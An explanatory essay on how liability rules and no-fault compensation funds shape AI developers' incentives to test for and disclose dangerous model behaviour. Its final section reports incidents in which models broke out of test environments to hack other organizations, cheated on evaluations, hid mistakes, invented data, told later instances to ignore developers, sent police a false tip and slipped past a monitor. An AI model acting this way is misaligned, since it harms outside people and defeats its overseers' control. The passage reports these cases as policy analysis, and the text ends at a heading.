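# How no-fault compensation schemes change incentives to find and disclose dangerous model behavior

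## What no-fault compensation is and what it would replace

No-fault compensation pays an injured person who proves a covered injury and its cause, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Governments have mostly adopted it where lawsuits served injured people badly, or where the threat of lawsuits was driving firms out of a useful activity. The United States uses it for workplace injuries and certain vaccine injuries, New Zealand for nearly every kind of accident, and Denmark and Sweden for injuries to patients. Most of these schemes also limit the right to sue.

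Policy researchers have begun to consider the same arrangement for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own through software and online accounts. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides the options into a "stick" of ordinary liability, a "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices, and a "net" of no-fault compensation. The choice affects how victims are compensated, and it also changes what a developer gains by looking for dangerous behavior in its models and what it risks by disclosing what it finds.

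### One injury under three rules

Suppose a man asks an AI agent to get him an earlier appointment for a scan. The clinic has none free, so the agent exploits a flaw in the booking software to delete another patient's appointment and give the man her slot. The patient, Ruth, waits seven weeks for a new appointment, and in that time a tumor destroys the sight in one of her eyes. Suppose also that months earlier the developer had run a test in which the same model tampered with a mock calendar, and that an engineer had written a memo about it.

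Ruth is fictional, but a similar case has been reported. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian man sent an AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation software and took another customer's spot.

Under fault liability, which lawyers call negligence, a company owes damages only if it took less than reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law, AI developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Ruth must prove that the developer fell short of that duty, that its failure led to the deleted appointment, and that the delay caused her to lose the eye. But she can see only that an appointment vanished, and she may never learn that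 an AI agent was involved. Linking a harm to the product, person or model that caused it is called tracing, and without it she has nobody to sue.

If she does sue, the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents, and the memo comes out. It is about the best evidence she could have, because courts typically refuse damages for injuries that a defendant could not foresee, and the memo shows that this developer could. If the developer had never run the test, there would be no memo. Her lawyers could then argue that a careful company would have tested, since courts treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence. She might also be able to prove fault without internal documents. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances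 alone. It is less clear which circumstances would show fault in Ruth's case.

If Ruth wins, the developer pays, perhaps together with the user or the supplier of the booking software. But a settlement is more likely. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle. If hers does, the public may see neither a judgment nor the memo.

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts have long applied this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas. Ruth would still have to trace the deleted appointment to the model and prove that the delay blinded her, but the developer's precautions would no longer matter. The memo would lose most of its usefulness to her, and the developer would have to pay whether or not anyone had written one. Liability for defective products is often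 called strict liability too, but the claimant must usually show a defect, and US states apply varying mixtures of strict and negligence-like standards.

Under a no-fault scheme, Ruth applies to a fund. She has to show that the scheme covers her kind of injury and that an AI agent caused it. An administrator checks the claim and pays, often by a fixed scale, with money developers or taxpayers have put in beforehand. Ruth probably gets her money sooner, but possibly less of it. The developer need not be a party to the claim. Unless the legislature adds something like discovery, the memo stays in the developer's files, and nobody outside the company learns that its staff had seen this behavior before.

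The term "no fault" can be confusing because many writers use it for strict liability. The law firm Pinsent Masons uses it for the British rule that makes businesses liable for physical harm from defective products. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, uses the phrase in response to the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liability makes whoever was responsible for the harm pay for it, whereas no-fault compensation comes from a fund, to which the responsible company may contribute no more than its competitors do.

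### Five choices in the design of a scheme

Legislators who set up a no-fault scheme have to decide which injuries it covers. Ruth's eye injury would qualify under almost any scheme. A scheme limited to bodily injury would pay nothing to a bakery whose bank account an agent had emptied, although theft by an agent is among the first harms that legal writers imagine. Coverage also determines what the administrators learn, since people have little reason to report losses the fund won't pay for. People who study AI safety define an incident as an event in which a model's behavior caused harm or could have. Near misses will not appear in a claims file because they have no claimant.

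They must also decide whether to have a bar on suing, a rule that the scheme's payment replaces some or all of the injured person's right to sue. A bar may be complete, or it may allow suits over deliberate or grossly careless conduct. Without a bar, the fund is an extra source of money for Ruth, and the developer has as much to fear from discovery as before. A complete bar removes that fear, but it also removes Ruth's reason to look for the memo, and no one else has a strong private interest in finding it. ARI's "carrot" gives a company immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, whereas a plain bar on suing gives immunity without requiring anything in return.

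The money for a scheme might come from general taxation, a charge on developers, or a surcharge on businesses that use AI. Taxpayer funding invites moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost of harm. One advantage of a fund over a lawsuit is that it can collect from the whole industry before a disaster happens, provided that somebody has estimated the disaster's size. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount.

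If developers pay, their contributions can take two forms. A flat levy, such as a fixed charge per user, does not depend on the developer's safety record. An experience-rated levy rises with the claims or harms attributed to the developer, much as a car insurance premium rises after an accident. A bar on suing reduces developers' incentive to take care, and experience rating restores some of it. However, experience rating works only as well as harms can be traced to the models that caused them, and it gives each developer a reason to blame another company's model.

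The easiest choice to overlook is what happens to the information about an incident. A fund could just check eligibility, pay and close the file, or it could have the power to demand logs and test results from the developer and a duty to publish what it learns. Its staff might then find a memo that a court settlement would have kept secret. Legislators can also add a reporting protection, a rule that an incident report cannot be used to sue or punish whoever made it. If the rule covers only the report, Ruth's lawyers can still seek the underlying logs, but if it covers the logs too, a developer could prevent awkward evidence from being used against it by reporting it.

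### Testing, reporting and sharing

A developer makes three separate decisions about dangerous behavior in its models. It decides whether to test for hazards before or after release, whether to report an incident to a regulator, the people affected or the public, and whether to share failure data, such as logs and analysis, with other developers and researchers so that they can look for the same fault elsewhere. A single legal rule can push these decisions in different directions, though people tend to discuss all three together as "transparency" or "safety culture".

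Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law, a form of fault liability, can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But Ruth's case suggests that testing protects a developer only if the developer acts on the results, and that a developer that ignores them is worse off in court than if it had never run the test, unless skipping the test would itself look careless.

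The incentive to report is worse. People like Ruth learn from a public report that they have a claim, and against whom, so the developer has done their tracing for them at its own expense. Strict liability only partly changes this. Carelessness no longer matters, so the report can't be used to prove it, but tracing the harm to the developer is now a large share of what the claimant has to prove.

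Liability encourages developers to share failure data less than it encourages any other safety work. Other companies and their users get most of the benefit, while the developer that shares spends staff time, loses trade secrets and leaves a longer paper trail. Sharing may also raise the legal standard for every developer, including the one that shared, because once a fault is common knowledge in the industry, a court can expect all of them to guard against it.

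If a fund, a complete bar on suing and a flat levy replace lawsuits, a developer can report an injury without facing a lawsuit or a higher contribution. But it also has less incentive to test, because it pays the same levy whether or not it prevents injuries, though customers and regulators may still punish carelessness. An experience-rated levy, which rises with the injuries attributed to a developer, restores the financial incentive to prevent injuries, but also the incentive to conceal them. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the levy rises and how likely outsiders are to trace the harm without the developer's report.

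### AI liability law in late 2026

In the United States today, Ruth would have to sue in an ordinary court, and it is hard to say how she would fare. Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI harm, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that current liability law would do more than new rules. But there are few precedents on who must pay for the damage when an agent goes wrong, or on how careful its developer has to be.

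The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long use of a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss several of the claims, including strict liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review. The decision only allowed the case to continue, but it may still be a turning point for claims about how companies design AI systems, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) presents it. Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), and a settlement sets no precedent. Stan also reports that courts have denied chatbots the protection of Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether a chatbot is a product remains in dispute. OpenAI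 has told a federal court that ChatGPT is not one, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

More rulings should follow, because the suits are multiplying. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate cases against OpenAI, mainly over allegedly unfounded safety claims. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. These are allegations, and a badly contained test can hurt outsiders. Still, a general counsel who reads the complaints will notice that OpenAI's disclosures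 have become evidence against it.

Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Supporters of strict liability have therefore turned to legislators. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argued in November that it would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking large profits from AI.

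The most detailed text is a model bill, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes. Its main argument is that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. The bill would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not help Ruth, who has the same problem of evidence on a smaller scale.

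Bills in Congress take other routes:

- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which would expose developers and operators to criminal and civil liability, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. Hawley has spoken of liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence and usually turns on what the defendant knew, so a memo like the one in Ruth's case would matter even more.
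- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Ruth, who never used the agent, is a third party.

By contrast, the White House's March 2026 policy framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Gabrielle Tran, 2026) examines this recommendation.

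In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to work alongside national fault rules and help victims of AI-related damage with their claims. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of agreement, so fault claims are now governed by each member state's law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A separate directive on defective products, due in December 2026, will make it easier to claim for harm from commercial AI software. It offers less to someone harmed by an AI agent during testing, before the developer has put it on the market. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission is looking into reportedly happened during testing.

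Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law here, according to an interview by Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the EU's existing AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Meanwhile, a German court has already held Google liable for its AI search summaries. In that June 2026 ruling, the court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves, according to Schneier (2026), *AI and Liability*.

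No government appears to operate a no-fault scheme written for AI harm, though there are proposals. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (H.-C. Tran, 2025), for example, proposes a state-backed fund, modeled on the vaccine programs, for harm from AI products that firms try out under a regulator's supervision. General accident schemes may already cover some cases. New Zealand's pays for accidental bodily injury regardless of fault, and an injury is not necessarily excluded because an AI agent contributed to it.

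## What a developer gains and loses by testing and reporting

A hypothetical developer is about to release an AI agent. There is a 20% chance that the agent contains a hazard that will cause $100 million of harm to outsiders. A test costs $2 million and always finds the hazard, and a fix costs another $5 million and always works. If the developer releases the agent with the hazard and says nothing after the harm, there is a 10% chance that someone will trace the harm to the company. If that happens, the victims have a 60% chance of winning a negligence suit and recovering the full $100 million.

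Testing the agent and fixing any hazard costs $3 million on average and prevents an average of $20 million in harm. The $3 million is $2 million for the test plus a 20% chance of a $5 million fix. Testing is worthwhile for society, but the developer will compare the $3 million only with the part of the harm it expects to pay for.

### Whether to test

Under fault liability, an untested release costs the developer $1.2 million on average. The developer pays only if the hazard exists (20%), someone traces the harm to it (10%) and the court finds it careless (60%). Under a no-fault scheme with a complete bar on suing and a flat levy, skipping the test costs nothing, because the developer can't be sued and its levy doesn't change. If the levy is instead experience-rated and charges the developer half of any harm traced to it, skipping the test costs $1 million on average. Under strict liability,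 the average cost is still only $2 million. A developer that cares only about money will skip the test under all of these rules.

The picture changes if outsiders can trace every harm:

| Rule | Cost of not testing, if outsiders trace 10% of harms | Cost of not testing, if they trace all harms | Extra cost of reporting a harm, if they trace 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | $1.2m | $12m | $54m |
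| Strict liability | $2m | $20m | $90m |
| No-fault, flat levy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No-fault, experience-rated levy | $1m | $10m | $45m |

With perfect tracing, the $3 million is worth spending under every rule except the flat levy. The break-even tracing rate is 15% under strict liability, 25% under fault liability and 30% under the rated levy. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but they suggest that a legislature should worry less about choosing between fault liability and a rated levy than about whether harms can be traced to models.

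### Whether to report

Now suppose the developer skipped the test and harm followed. Its engineers have worked out that the agent caused the harm, but nobody outside the company knows. If the developer reports this, it faces a suit that it will lose 60% of the time, at an expected cost of $60 million. If it keeps quiet, it has only a 10% chance of facing that suit, so its expected cost is $6 million, which is $54 million less. Under the rated levy, the developer pays $50 million if it reports and an expected $5 million if it doesn't, a difference of $45 million. Under the flat levy, it pays the same whether or not it reports, so a little embarrassment or staff time may be enough to keep it quiet.

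So a levy that rewards testing also penalizes disclosure, and raising the levy increases that penalty. To make testing worthwhile when outsiders trace only 10% of harms, the rated levy would have to exceed $150 million, one and a half times the harm. Reporting would then cost the developer an extra $135 million. Better tracing helps with both problems. At a tracing rate of 50%, the original $50 million levy is enough to make the developer test, and the extra cost of reporting falls to $25 million. Evidence from workers' compensation bears on whether companies facing rated premiums prevent injuries or hide them.

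### Penalties for silence

A legislature could also punish silence directly. Let L be what the developer pays if it reports a harm, t the chance that someone traces an unreported harm to it, and F an additional penalty for having kept quiet. Reporting costs L. Silence costs t(L + F) on average, because the developer pays both the ordinary charge and the penalty, but only if someone finds out. Reporting is cheaper when L < t(L + F), or

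F > L(1 − t)/t

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives a general version of this condition for law enforcement. People report their own violations if the charge for reporting is no higher than the sanction for concealment multiplied by the chance of detection. With the rated levy of $50 million, the penalty added to the levy for concealment has to exceed $450 million if outsiders trace 10% of harms, but only $50 million if they trace half.

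A penalty that large would also solve the testing problem. A developer that expects to report every harm expects to pay the full $50 million each time, so skipping the test costs it $10 million on average. But $450 million is four and a half times the harm, and some developers could not pay it. Kaplow and Shavell cap sanctions in their model for a similar reason, and suggest interpreting the cap as the offender's wealth.

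The alternative is a discount for those who report. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, people who report pay what they could have expected to pay by staying silent, which is $5 million in the example. The authorities save the cost of investigating people who have already confessed, and those who dislike risk can pay a fixed sum instead of risking being caught. The discount by itself leaves deterrence unchanged. That is normally an advantage, but here skipping the test still costs $1 million, so the developer reports its harms and does nothing to prevent them.

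A combination works better. Suppose a developer pays $16 million for a harm it reports and a total of $165 million for one it conceals, if it is discovered. Reporting then costs slightly less than silence, which costs $16.5 million on average. Skipping the test costs $3.2 million, slightly more than testing and fixing. The penalty can be much smaller than $450 million, although the total for concealment is still larger than the harm.

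All of this assumes that the developer knows what its agent did. A fair penalty for silence would apply only to a company that knew of the harm, and a company that never monitors its agents after release has nothing to report. Under the $50 million levy with the $450 million penalty, a developer that doesn't monitor expects to pay $5 million for each harm, while one that does monitor pays $50 million. The penalty for silence therefore gives developers a reason not to monitor, unless the law also requires them to keep and examine logs.

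### Reasons not to know

Economists have studied the incentive to look for risks separately from the incentive to take care. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want, because someone who pays for all the harm they cause gains from information exactly what society gains. With perfect tracing, the hypothetical developer under strict liability compares $20 million with $3 million, as society would. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarize Shavell's result and the work that followed it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

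Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in a separate 1992 article that a negligence rule can give people too much reason to investigate risks. Someone who learns what care the law requires, and takes it, escapes liability even for the accidents that careful people still cause. The information is then worth more to that person than the harm it prevents. Shavell compared several versions of the negligence rule. In some, liability depends only on the precautions a person took, and in others it also depends on whether they tried to find out about the risk. He concluded that whether people learn the right amount depends on the version of the rule.

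AI developers may find hazards that they don't know how to fix. Suppose that the invented developer has no fix available and intends to release the agent anyway. A test can then only hurt it in court. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites court cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of which hazards they knew about or could have known about. If the test record raises the chance of losing a suit from 60% to 90%, the expected cost of an unreported harm rises from $6 million to $9 million, and the developer has also spent $2 million on testing.

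Under strict liability or either kind of levy, the record would not change what the developer owes. This is probably the best argument that a no-fault scheme could encourage testing, but it has limits. A developer that finds an unfixable hazard can delay the release, and the law ought to reward that. Courts can also hold a company responsible for failing to test, which makes ignorance a poor defense. *Operational Agency* compares AI developers with a tugboat operator who failed to get the means to learn of a danger, and argues that a developer that ignores warning signs is in a weaker position.

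Companies may also avoid keeping written records after an incident. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for limiting liability, and they bury forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, and the authors see no reason to expect AI to be different. They want disclosure mandates and clearer rules on who is liable, and they warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a safety certificate.

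Bajtelsmit and Thistle object instead that the earlier theory ignores insurance. In their model, potential injurers dislike risk, information costs nothing, and competing insurers sell full coverage at a fair price. An injurer may still prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is. It can buy insurance priced for the average risk if it stays ignorant, but if it investigates, it may discover that its activity is the dangerous kind and face higher premiums and more expensive precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble "classification risk". When it outweighs the benefit of choosing precautions better, the private value of information is negative under both negligence and strict liability.

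How far this applies to AI developers is uncertain. The owners of a large technology company can spread their risks, so the company may be less averse to uncertain premiums than a person or a small start-up would be. Insurers can also raise premiums after a claim, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle acknowledge, so insurance doesn't remove every financial reason to take care. Still, their model is a reason not to base levies for a no-fault fund on developers' own test results, because developers would then have a new reason not to test if testing could raise their levies.

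### When the law requires disclosure

The invented example also leaves out customers, who may punish a developer for bad news or for suspicious silence. Customers are central to the model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. Customers cannot observe this themselves, and they decide whether to buy based on what the firm tells them.

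If there is no liability and no duty to disclose, a firm publishes good test results and hides bad ones. Customers become only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because they can't tell whether it is hiding bad results or never tested.

A duty to disclose makes testing less valuable to a firm, because the firm can no longer suppress a bad result. It also makes customers think better of a firm that hasn't tested, because they know it isn't hiding anything. Fewer firms test as a result, so customers see all the results but there are fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can end up better or worse off. Even with mandatory disclosure, firms will usually test too little, because they capture only part of the value of testing. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

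A negligence rule doesn't change these conclusions in the model, because firms take the required care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, the duty to disclose makes no difference. Customers know that the firm will compensate them in full, so they don't care how risky the product is. The firm still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for the harm and must set a price that covers it. If customers can protect themselves, for example by restricting what an agent may do, the firm will disclose bad news voluntarily, because their precautions reduce the compensation it has to pay.

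A no-fault fund that fully compensated customers would make them equally indifferent to risk. If a flat levy financed the fund, a developer's payments would not rise with the harm it caused, so neither its customers nor its own costs would give it a reason to investigate. In practice, funds often pay less than the full loss, so customers still have some reason to care. But people like Ruth, the patient whose appointment somebody else's agent deleted, are not customers, and developers may not lose sales over risks to them.

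Polinsky and Shavell probably overstate the danger of mandatory disclosure for AI. In the liability part of their model, a firm chooses its precautions before it learns about the risk, so a test can affect the price and the number of sales but cannot lead to a safer product. AI developers can retrain a model, restrict its access to tools or delay its release after a test, so testing is valuable even to a developer that has to publish the results.

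The problem would also disappear if the government could directly require the right amount of testing. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how limited such rules tend to be. US regulations require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for toxic smoke. A regulator of AI agents would have a harder job, because it would have to specify tests for behavior nobody has seen yet.

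For this reason, regulation is unlikely to replace liability altogether. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that it is generally best to use both, because regulators don't know enough about the risks and companies that face liability may escape suit or lack the money to pay. In the invented example, a regulator that knew enough could require the $2 million test without relying on anyone to trace the harm.

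Some governments already require AI companies to report incidents. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that California requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to report critical safety incidents and penalizes those that don't, but creates no new liability for the harm itself. In the formula, California has added an F and left L to the ordinary courts. Companies might not comply, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, including for adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.

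*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar suggestion from participants in a workshop on AI risk. They were concerned that developers, evaluators and governments that discover a risk before anyone can reduce it may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to European aviation law, which combines a duty to report with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture" that avoids punishing people for honest mistakes. It proposes something similar for incident reports under the EU's AI Act. Aviation's protections mainly cover the people who report, however, and an airline still has to compensate crash victims. If a reporting protection also erased a developer's liability for the harm, L would fall to zero and the developer would lose its financial reason to prevent the harm.

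### Warnings that help competitors

Economists have begun to model AI companies, and small changes in their assumptions can alter the results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model and bargains with competing firms that build products on it. An earlier study with one supplier and one firm found that weak safety regulation could backfire. That effect does not appear in the newer model, which is a reason for caution about simple examples, including the one above.

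Competition matters even more when a developer decides whether to share its findings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory with verifiable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads the warning may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this and withhold their findings more often.

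Paying laboratories to report does not solve the problem, because in Ding's model a subsidy produces more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one. Doubling a laboratory's total return from reporting quadruples how often the competitor accelerates, as long as the competitor responds only some of the time. Someone who checked only the number and content of the warnings would miss the increase in acceleration.

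If a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk on balance, even though they provoke the competitor. Because the laboratory would also suffer from an accident, it would not publish a warning that made one more likely. An outside reward, such as a subsidy, removes this safeguard. Ding finds that the subsidy that minimizes accidents is above zero only when the laboratory itself has little to lose from an accident, and even then the subsidy should have a cap.

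Ding's model contains no courts or compensation fund, but relief from liability would probably act much like a subsidy, because both raise the net return from reporting. The concern applies mostly to warnings about impressive capabilities. Competitors would learn little about who is winning the race from a report that an agent deleted a patient's appointment. The model is also purely theoretical, and Ding notes that public records don't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model changed OpenAI's release schedule.

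Ding also examines a case in which some of the more advanced laboratories use a confidential channel alongside public warnings, and the competitor becomes much less likely to speed up after each public warning. The administrator of a no-fault fund could provide such a channel if the law allowed it to receive failure data in confidence and pass the necessary details to defenders. Victims would then depend on the administrator to tell them when a confidential report explained their injuries.

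## What AI developers disclosed in 2026 under ordinary liability law

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their models breaking into other organizations' computers, hiding mistakes and sending false information to the police. No compensation scheme shielded either company from lawsuits, and no law clearly required a public report of most of these incidents. A developer that cared only about money might have kept quiet. The two companies' behavior is therefore a useful baseline for judging a no-fault scheme, though an imperfect one, because the incidents seem to have done little lasting damage and outsiders know only about those that somebody disclosed.

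### The incidents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced the most serious incident on July 16, five days before OpenAI acknowledged it. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. The steps leading up to the breach began in May, according to Fortune (2026). The attack itself began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

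The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* notes that teams at OpenAI observed misaligned activity by agents in late May, about six weeks before the attack itself, and failed to raise the alarm. In a negligence suit, that observation could serve the same purpose as the engineer's memo in Ruth's case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company still published a full technical report in late August, after an investigation that it checked with outside advisers.

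On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Models had concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). One unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 of these.

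Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. In one case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic identified the cases on July 24, notified the affected organizations on July 27, and published the report on July 30.

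A fourth break-in came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It had happened in January, and the July search had missed it. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, after scanning roughly 481 million records and finding nothing else of similar severity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident of its own on August 4. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23.

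Anthropic's October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), concerned less serious behavior but caused more political trouble. It lists cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved murder. The tip arrived on July 18 and went to a spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28 (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

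A Claude model filed 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department about the applications on October 8, and officials said they had processed none of them (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
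| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Attack proper from July 8, 2026 | Warning signs at OpenAI in late May; Hugging Face knew of the attack by July 16 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Claude models break into three organizations | April 2026 onward | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond the scope of a UK government test | Before August 4 | By August 4 | August 4 (the tester) |
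| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August | September 9 |
| Six further OpenAI incidents | October 2025 onward | By September 16 | September 16 |
| Claude sends a false homicide tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | May and August | By October 8 | October 9 |

There may be many more incidents than the published cases. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total depends heavily on what counts as an incident, and many may be trivial. Still, the published cases are a small selection, chosen mostly by the companies themselves.

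### Slow discovery and quick reports

The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about the false tip, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, so a law requiring a report immediately after discovery would have shortened the wait by at most nine days. Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins also came before discovery. Anthropic published the first three six days after identifying them, but the one from January had been in its records for about seven months before Anthropic identified it.

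In these cases, a duty to monitor would have mattered more than a duty to report. OpenAI had a similar gap. An employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. Both companies have since promised closer monitoring, which would give them more incidents to disclose and give anyone who sues them more evidence.

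Quick reports also contain mistakes. In July, Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped once it realized its target was real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same exercise, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic also reported in September, but not in July, that one model had deleted records.

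Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and that its analysis had been limited because it wanted to publish promptly. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote one report to discredit the other. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise waiting for the full analysis next time, even though other developers might need the preliminary one to check their own systems. Legal protection for early reports would reduce this problem, as long as it did not excuse companies that knowingly misled people.

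Besides listing incidents, Anthropic published the record of the malicious-code case so that others could study it, and built tests that recreate parts of the break-ins. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models engaged in the behavior about 30% of the time. One kind of monitor would have missed the malicious-code case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Other developers can use that finding to check their own monitors. But if one of the newer models causes a similar harm, the 30% figure will help the victim argue that Anthropic knew the risk. Anthropic cautions that the tests are simulations, and that the models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

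Anthropic didn't name the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified the organizations, but their customers might not know what had happened, because they depend on the organizations to tell them if a break-in exposes their data. Customers who don't know about a break-in can't file claims for it, so a fund that relied on claims would miss them unless the administrator could require the developer or the organization to notify everyone affected.

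### Why the companies came forward

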